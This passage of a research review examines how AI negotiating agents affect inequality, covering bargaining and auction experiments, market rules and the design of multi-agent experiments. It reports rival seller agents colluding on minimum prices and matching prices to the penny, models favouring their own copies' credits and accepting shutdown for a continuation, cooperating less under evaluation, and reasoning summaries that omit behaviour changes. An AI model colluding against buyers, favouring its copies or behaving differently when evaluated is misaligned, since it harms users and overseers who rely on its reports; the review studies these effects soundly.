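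When the researchers increased the number of goods from two to ten, giving agents exact values instead of a ranking raised the total gain for nine of the ten models and hardly changed it for the tenth. With so many possible trades, a ranking no longer gives agents enough information to find the best ones.

In the bargaining game, the total gain from a deal was fixed and the price only divided it. The researchers scored each deal as four times the buyer's share multiplied by the seller's share, so an even split scores 1 and a deal that gives everything to one side scores 0. When Grok 4.7 agents could exchange up to six messages, they reached a deal 80% of the time if they knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, and every time if they knew each other's limits. But the deals were less even when they knew each other's limits. The average score per deal fell from 0.89, about that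 of a 67–33 split, to 0.17, about that of a 96–4 split.

The agent that spoke first usually had an advantage. With only two messages, an offer and a reply, GPT-5.1 sellers that knew the buyer's limit got 97% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded. Even when only the responder knew both limits, it could still get less than the agent making the offer.

The largest losses came in the auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. The program matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next pair, and stopped when a buyer offered less than a seller asked. When exact values were available, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many profitable trades failed. The total gain fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7.

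Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with one another. Exact values again reduced total gains in the auctions, by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points depending on the pair. These results combine both role assignments, so they show how information affects a mixed market but not which model gets the larger share.

### Whether the advantage grows

These experiments show an advantage within a short market, but not whether earlier gains increase that advantage, because none of them follows users from one market to the next. Participants in Project Deal started each of the four parallel markets with the same budget, and the MIT agents negotiated each deal separately. Rerunning a trading floor in Project Swap repeats a market rather than continuing it.

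The advantage could compound if users spent their gains on better agents. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers on two of its ChatGPT plans. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that such agents could help people who had never had the time or money for a professional negotiator. But she warned that the best agents could widen existing gaps in bargaining power if they go to the wealthy first.

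A fixed subscription fee also favours people who trade more. In Project Deal, Opus's advantage was roughly 12% of the mean price. If a better agent improved prices by that much, a $20 monthly fee would pay for itself only for users who traded more than about $167 a month. This is only an illustration, because the percentage might be different for expensive items.

### Equal access, labels and market rules

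Equal access to the stronger agent would remove most of the price advantage in Project Deal. If a seller switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by $2.68, and if the buyer then switched too, it would fall by $2.45. Assuming the two effects add up, the price would end up $0.23 higher than with Haiku on both sides. If everyone paid for a better agent, any remaining benefit would have to come from finding worthwhile deals that weaker agents would miss.

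However, giving both sides the same model does not guarantee an equal split. The GPT-5.1 buyers and sellers had the same ability, but whichever made the first offer could take almost everything. Users may also have different disagreement points (what each gets if there is no deal), and equally good agents would not change that.

If everyone uses the same model, competition may suffer as well. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical costs set prices as rival sellers. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny, so banning private messages would not have been enough to protect buyers.

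Another possible response is to disclose each agent's quality. Project Deal hid this information from users, and Erdogan and colleagues disclosed what agents valued but not how capable they were. With a label, users could choose a better agent or set a firm price limit. But the label could also help strong agents find weak ones. An Opus seller would earn more by choosing a Haiku buyer, which pays about $2.45 more for the same item. Weaker agents might then get more deals on worse terms, much as unconditional cooperators did when defectors learned to seek them out. A visible label could also provoke prejudice, since people made lower offers to players labelled AI even when their actual positions were equal. Telling only an agent's own user about its quality would avoid both problems.

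Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that proposed trades to maximise the total gain, and both agents had to accept each trade. When the mediator had exact values, it achieved nearly the best possible total. In the same markets, agents negotiating directly did better with only rankings than with exact values. A marketplace could therefore give private values to a mediator without showing them to the other side. But a mediator that maximises the total may still propose an uneven deal, so a fair split would need to be a separate goal.

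Longer negotiations also made splits more equal in some cases. When agents knew each other's limits, going from two messages to six raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score per deal from 0.24 to 0.92, equivalent to moving from a 94–6 split to 64–36. Grok 4.7's sellers, however, still got 99% of the surplus when they spoke first and 17% when the buyer did.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. The failed trades in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions suggest that such auctions would have to limit what bidders know about one another, or at least let them revise their prices. Researchers could compare such rules in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which customer agents negotiate with business agents.

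Companies are starting to write their own rules. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about when an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how wary it should be of the other side's AI. France's competition authority has called for open standards so that no dominant company can set the rules for these markets alone. Rules also need enforcement. Anthropic points out that agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, so an agent that extracts private information from one user's agent can move on to the next.

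## How to design an experiment or simulation that can tell these effects apart

Most studies so far have varied one part of the process at a time. Stallen and colleagues compared chosen with assigned partners, but all their groups had unequal endowments, so the results do not show what partner choice does among equals. Project Deal assigned models at random, but every agent could choose whom to trade with. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of language-model agents did 29% to 87% worse on average, depending on the measure, when the game gave a leader more power. To find out how partner choice, unequal alternatives and bargaining combine, a researcher has to vary all three in one experiment.

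### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and evolutionary models | Which behaviour is stable or spreads under stated assumptions | That real agents behave this way |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether agents can learn a behaviour from reward | That agents which fail to cooperate lack an incentive to do so |
| Language-model agents | How particular models act with particular prompts | That people would act the same way |
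| Experiments with people | How people respond to particular rules and stakes | That software agents would respond the same way |

Reinforcement learning agents can fail to learn to cooperate even when they would be rewarded for it, as happened in the task with the shared key.

Running the same game with several kinds of agent can help show whether an effect comes from the rules or from the agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gave identical random endowments to 216 people, to language-model agents and to programs that reason with probabilities. If all three kinds respond the same way to a better alternative, the effect probably comes from the rules.

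### Eight conditions

Suppose eight agents play 50 rounds. In each round the agents form pairs, and each pair can earn 10 to split between the partners. After the split, each partner decides whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3, which is the social dilemma from the first section. The dilemma stays the same throughout, while three other features vary.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
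|---|---|---|
| Matching | The program pairs agents at random | Agents choose partners, and both must agree |
| Alternatives | Every agent gets 2 without a deal | Four agents get 4 without a deal and four get 0 |
| Split | Each partner gets 5 | The partners negotiate |

Combining these versions in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

Several design choices help rule out other explanations for a difference between the two versions. The average payoff without a deal is 2 in both versions, so unequal alternatives do not make the population richer or poorer. Every pair earns 10, so an agent with a good alternative is no more productive than the others. In the three-agent example, A was more productive and also had better alternatives, so its 9-to-3 split does not separate the two effects. Agents receive their solo payoff automatically when talks fail, so it is a disagreement payoff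 rather than an outside option.

Agents should also see the same records of past behavior under random matching as under partner choice. Otherwise the experiment would mix up the effect of choosing partners with the effect of knowing their reputations.

The Nash bargaining solution gives a testable prediction. Strong agents get 4 without a deal, and weak agents get 0. If we ignore the dilemma, a strong agent gets 7 with a weak partner and 5 with a strong one. Four of its seven possible partners are weak, so under random matching a strong agent averages about 6.1 and a weak agent about 3.9, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.11. If agents can choose partners, two weak agents can pair up and get 5 each. A strong agent that wants a weak partner then has to offer 5 as well, and the coefficient falls to zero.

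### What to measure

If every pair makes a deal and all agents cooperate fully, the population earns 56 per round. A lower total means that some agents are missing deals or withholding help. To measure inequality, the researcher can calculate the Gini coefficient from each agent's earnings over all 50 rounds.

Separating the part of the payoff gap due to inclusion in deals from the part due to their terms takes one more step here than it did for the players labelled AI, because agents without a deal may still earn something. A strong agent without a deal gets 4, and the extra step is to count this separately from what it gains through bargaining.

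A coefficient cannot show whether the same agents stay on top. *The biased interaction game* (2026) plots each agent's final position against its starting one, which shows how agents moved. In the eight-condition design, a researcher could compare ranks in rounds 1 to 25 with ranks in rounds 26 to 50. If ranks were random, two of the top four agents would stay in the top four on average. The comparison should use what agents earn in each half, because a large early lead can keep an agent ahead in accumulated wealth long after its advantage has gone.

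### Isolating the effect of partner choice

Suppose the experiment produced these Gini coefficients with negotiated splits. The numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| | Random matching | Partner choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal alternatives | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Unequal alternatives | 0.12 | 0.28 | +0.16 |

Partner choice raises inequality by 0.06 even among agents with equal alternatives, perhaps because many of them want the same partner. The part of the effect that depends on unequal alternatives is therefore 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. A researcher who ran only the top-left and bottom-right conditions would see a rise of 0.24 and could not tell what caused it.

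For ideal Nash bargainers, the same calculation gives (0 − 0.11) − (0 − 0) = −0.11. The sign matters as much as the size, because a negative result would mean that partner choice protects agents with poor alternatives, while a positive result would mean that it worsens their disadvantage.

Repeating the calculation with fixed even splits helps show how much of the effect comes from bargaining. Agents cannot bargain under that rule, so any remaining effect must come from who gets a deal and who receives help. If the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.02, bargaining would account for most of it.

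### Controls

Each pair of models should play the game twice, swapping roles, so that the advantage of the strong role can be separated from the advantage of the better model. For example, if two models split 10 points, model X might get 7 in the strong role and model Y might get 6 when it has that role. The strong role then averages 6.5 points and the weak role 3.5, so the role's advantage is 3. X averages 5.5 and Y 4.5, so X's advantage is 1. In games where the total can vary, it should be measured separately from the split, because *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found in more than 5,000 games that more capable models increased joint gains and also took more from weaker ones.

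Names, seats and the order of options should rotate too. In the mixed groups in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, each model occupied a fixed block of seats within a condition, so the apparent effect of a group's composition could partly reflect seating. All the conditions with partner choice should also show agents the same information about others' choices, because seeing those choices could make some partners much more popular than others. This happened with songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), where the average Gini coefficient of 48 songs' market shares was 0.45 when language-model agents chose independently and 0.79 under strong social influence.

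A known final round can change the result. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, groups of Qwen3-235B agents usually contributed their fair share for nine rounds and then stopped in the tenth. They reached the target in only 2% of games, though they would have reached it in every game by repeating their previous move. To hide the end, a program can continue the game after each round with a probability of 98%, which gives 50 rounds on average. Drawing the game lengths in advance and using the same ones in every condition keeps differences in length from distorting the comparison. Experimenters should also tell some populations when the game ends, to measure how much cooperation depends on the uncertainty.

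Prompts need at least as much care. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximising player as prose, a bullet list or a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the format alone changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The change was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how agents saw their history usually moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by less than 10 points. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a prompt change that doesn't affect one model won't affect another.

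An experiment with 20 populations per condition could use four prompt wordings, each in five populations. The effect of partner choice would be more credible if it had the same sign under all four. Other researchers also need the exact prompts and code to repeat the experiment. *ODD+LLM* (2026) reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and counted 705 choices that the papers left unspecified, about 25 per paper.

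Failed replies can also distort the results. *The Energy Society* (2026) substituted a default action when an agent made an error, about three times per run. If the default is to reject a deal, these errors look like hard bargaining, so reports should give the number of errors in each condition.

### Why the population is the independent unit

An experiment with 20 populations of eight agents over 50 rounds produces 8,000 decisions if each agent makes one per round, but only 20 independent outcomes. Decisions within a population are not independent, because one early defection can change whom everyone in that population works with for the remaining rounds. It has no effect on the other 19 populations. Each population also has a single Gini coefficient, so the experiment produces only 20 measurements of inequality.

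*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of a model remain independent after they interact. Eight copies of Qwen3-122B discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers changed about twice as much as those of copies that had the same private instructions but no discussion. However, much of this change also occurred when agents wrote at length alone, and agents can change their answers without becoming more alike. The correlation between agents in the same run is more direct evidence of whether they remained independent, and it ranged from −0.08 to 0.13.

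Even a small correlation matters. For groups of m agents with a correlation of r, the number of independent observations shrinks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With eight agents and a correlation of r = 0.13 between them, the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)r, is 1.91, so the eight agents carry about as much information as four independent ones. The loss is far greater with 400 decisions per population. If every two decisions in the same population had a correlation of 0.05, the 8,000 decisions in total would carry about as much information as 380 independent ones.

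A few populations per condition are not enough. There are 20 ways to divide six populations into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation between conditions gives a two-sided permutation p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four populations per condition, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

Isolating the effect of partner choice needs even more data, because the estimate combines four averages. If Gini coefficients vary between populations with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 20 populations per condition give the estimate a standard error of about 0.045. The invented effect of 0.10 would be just over two standard errors from zero. All eight conditions would need 160 populations and 64,000 decisions.

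Matching populations across conditions can reduce noise. A researcher can start each set of eight populations with the same models, names and roles, then compare the populations within each set. Ali used a similar approach to study vetoes, making 1,644 model calls but drawing conclusions from paired games.

### Concern for others or strategic cooperation

An agent may help a partner because it values the partner's welfare or because it expects something in return. Either motive can produce the same cooperation rate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) presents a method for telling them apart by changing one possible reason for cooperation at a time.

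In their simulated platform, a model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits per round to keep running. It chooses between two packages that assign tasks or credits to itself and to another model. The researchers varied three things:

- What the choice affects: credits, which have many uses, or a kind of task the model prefers, which is less useful for strategic purposes. Some choices also led to one of the models being shut down.
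- Who the partner is: the model's own "continuation", a "fork" of it, another instance with a different history, or a different model. Some descriptions of different models added that the partner had similar goals or similar capabilities, or that it spent spare resources on video games.
- What cooperation can achieve: in the baseline, the partner never learns of the choice. In a public version, future partners can see it. In a third version, the prompt describes an evaluation that scores each model on its average credits over many runs.

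If a model gives more to the same partner when its choices are public, it has a strategic reason for cooperating. If it treats a continuation and a fork differently, strategy is a poor explanation, because the model was told in the prompt that both had the same weights and context as itself. Equal treatment would not rule strategy in or out, since the model could care about both equally.

| Model | Private choices | Public choices | Evaluation on average credits |
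|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as much as its own, and others' credits less | Gave more credits and preferred tasks | Cooperated much less |
| GLM 5.3 | Showed some concern for every kind of partner | Gave more to less similar partners | Cooperated less |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Valued nearly all partners' credits as much as its own | Changed little | Favoured credits for its own copies |

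GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as concern for others that depends on how close those others seem to the model. It could also be self-interest, if the model counts a continuation as itself. Their evidence that Claude Fable 5.1 cooperates mostly for non-strategic reasons is also limited, because the model already cooperated so much in private that making its choices public could not have increased cooperation much.

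The models' written reasoning alone would not have settled the matter. Several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. It mentioned being in a test or simulation in only 4 of 400 sampled responses, although about a third of the prompts explicitly said it was in one. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour in such settings changes easily with the framing, so they offer the results mainly as a demonstration of the method.

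### Treating models as strategies

A bargaining agent's average score depends on its opponents. Empirical game-theoretic analysis accounts for this by treating each combination of model and prompt as one strategy in a larger game. Researchers run every pairing many times, enter the average payoffs in a table, and look for an equilibrium in which no user would gain by switching to another model or prompt.

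Suppose users choose between two negotiating agents, Soft and Tough, and each pair of agents divides 10. Two Soft agents get 5 each. When Tough meets Soft, Tough gets 7 and Soft gets 3. Two Tough agents often fail to agree and average 1 each. If everyone uses Soft, a user gains 2 by switching to Tough. If everyone uses Tough, a user gains 2 by switching to Soft. In equilibrium, half the users choose each agent and everyone averages 4, less than the 5 they would get if all used Soft. Tough would outscore Soft in a tournament against Soft opponents, but the results would not show this loss.

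*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, applied the method to nine language-model variants, along with reinforcement learners and hand-written strategies. The agents divided items they valued differently. The paper measured regret (what a user could gain by switching), total welfare, and whether either side would prefer the other's share. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid hand-written strategy, also called Tough, exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models of the time.

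Such an equilibrium covers only the strategies in the table, and predictions about which of them will spread depend on further assumptions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* used payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which of five models would win if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, which formed a single group, Qwen3-235B won because an agent that contributes less than its groupmates always earns more than they do. With 30 agents mixing at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed almost exactly its fair share, won when the risk of loss was moderate or high. The predicted winner therefore depended on population size, and removing a model from the comparison could also change it.

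### A control without selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* included a comparison, missing from Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, in which success did not affect which agents survived.

Each population had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another charged them for the length of their output. Bankrupt agents left, and the model created replacements by varying the prompts of profitable agents. In the control, two random agents left each round, and the prompts for their replacements came from random survivors.

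| Condition | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for output | 37% | 10% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines and ended 27 points above the control. In the market that charged for output, accuracy fell by 27 points and ended 57 points below the control. A before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of selection in the market with fines and understated it in the market that charged for output. The rise in the control was not statistically significant with ten runs, so rewriting may have contributed less than these figures suggest.

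A study of whether partner selection makes language-model agents more generous over generations needs the same control. Agents would still choose partners and write new strategies, but the program would pick survivors at random and replace the same number of agents as in the main condition.

### Similar averages, different individuals

Language-model agents may match people's average behaviour for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used nine open models to repeat a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Llama 4 agents came closest to the human cooperation rate and reproduced its early decline and later levelling off.

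The individual agents were much less like people. On a regular grid, people's cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the agents. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours than people did, and on the grid their response after defecting was the opposite of people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random made the spread more realistic in some networks but did not correct these responses.

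The agents' narrow spread in cooperation rates matters for partner selection because, in Russell and colleagues' model, the benefit of leaving defectors is proportional to the variance in those rates. On the grid, the variance was about 0.029 for people and 0.005 for the agents. A simulation with such uniform agents could greatly understate how much partner choice helps cooperation among people and how unequal their earnings become.

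Researchers can check individual behaviour before running the full simulation. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), a study of how people find marriage partners, compared its agents' preferences with human data before examining outcomes for the whole market. For the eight-condition design, it is important to check whether agents ask for more when their alternatives improve. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people adapted to their bargaining position, but the four language models made extreme offers regardless of it. If agents ignore their alternatives, the experiment may find no effect of unequal alternatives even though people would respond strongly. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons and found that models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to game-theoretic predictions than people.

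### Familiar games and short horizons

A language model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat what it has read about the game. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the choices "green" and "brown" to make this less likely, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. Changing the payoffs so that cooperation helps nobody is a stronger test. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, four of the five models contributed about as much without a risk of loss as with one.

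The prompt's wording still affects how to interpret such a result. With neutral wording and no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 of its 40 units on average. When the prompt added that only the model's own final cash payoff mattered, it contributed 0.3. The original prompt did not state a goal, so the model's contributions under it may have reflected a guess about what the researchers wanted.

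Fifty rounds may also be too few to show whether a disadvantage becomes entrenched. Some of the learning agents described earlier needed a million episodes to reach stable behaviour, and Foley and colleagues' cycles of wealth could outlast a simulation of that length. Longer runs help only if something carries over from round to round, such as savings, reputation or learned expectations.

A lasting gap does not prove entrenchment, because the original cause may still be present. An agent that gets 4 without a deal in every round has the same advantage in round 50 as in round 1. To test for entrenchment, a researcher can give all agents equal alternatives from round 26 and let the game continue. If the gap closes at once, it depended on the current alternatives. If agents that started in the weak role still get worse terms or fewer partners many rounds later, their earlier losses are still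 putting them at a disadvantage.
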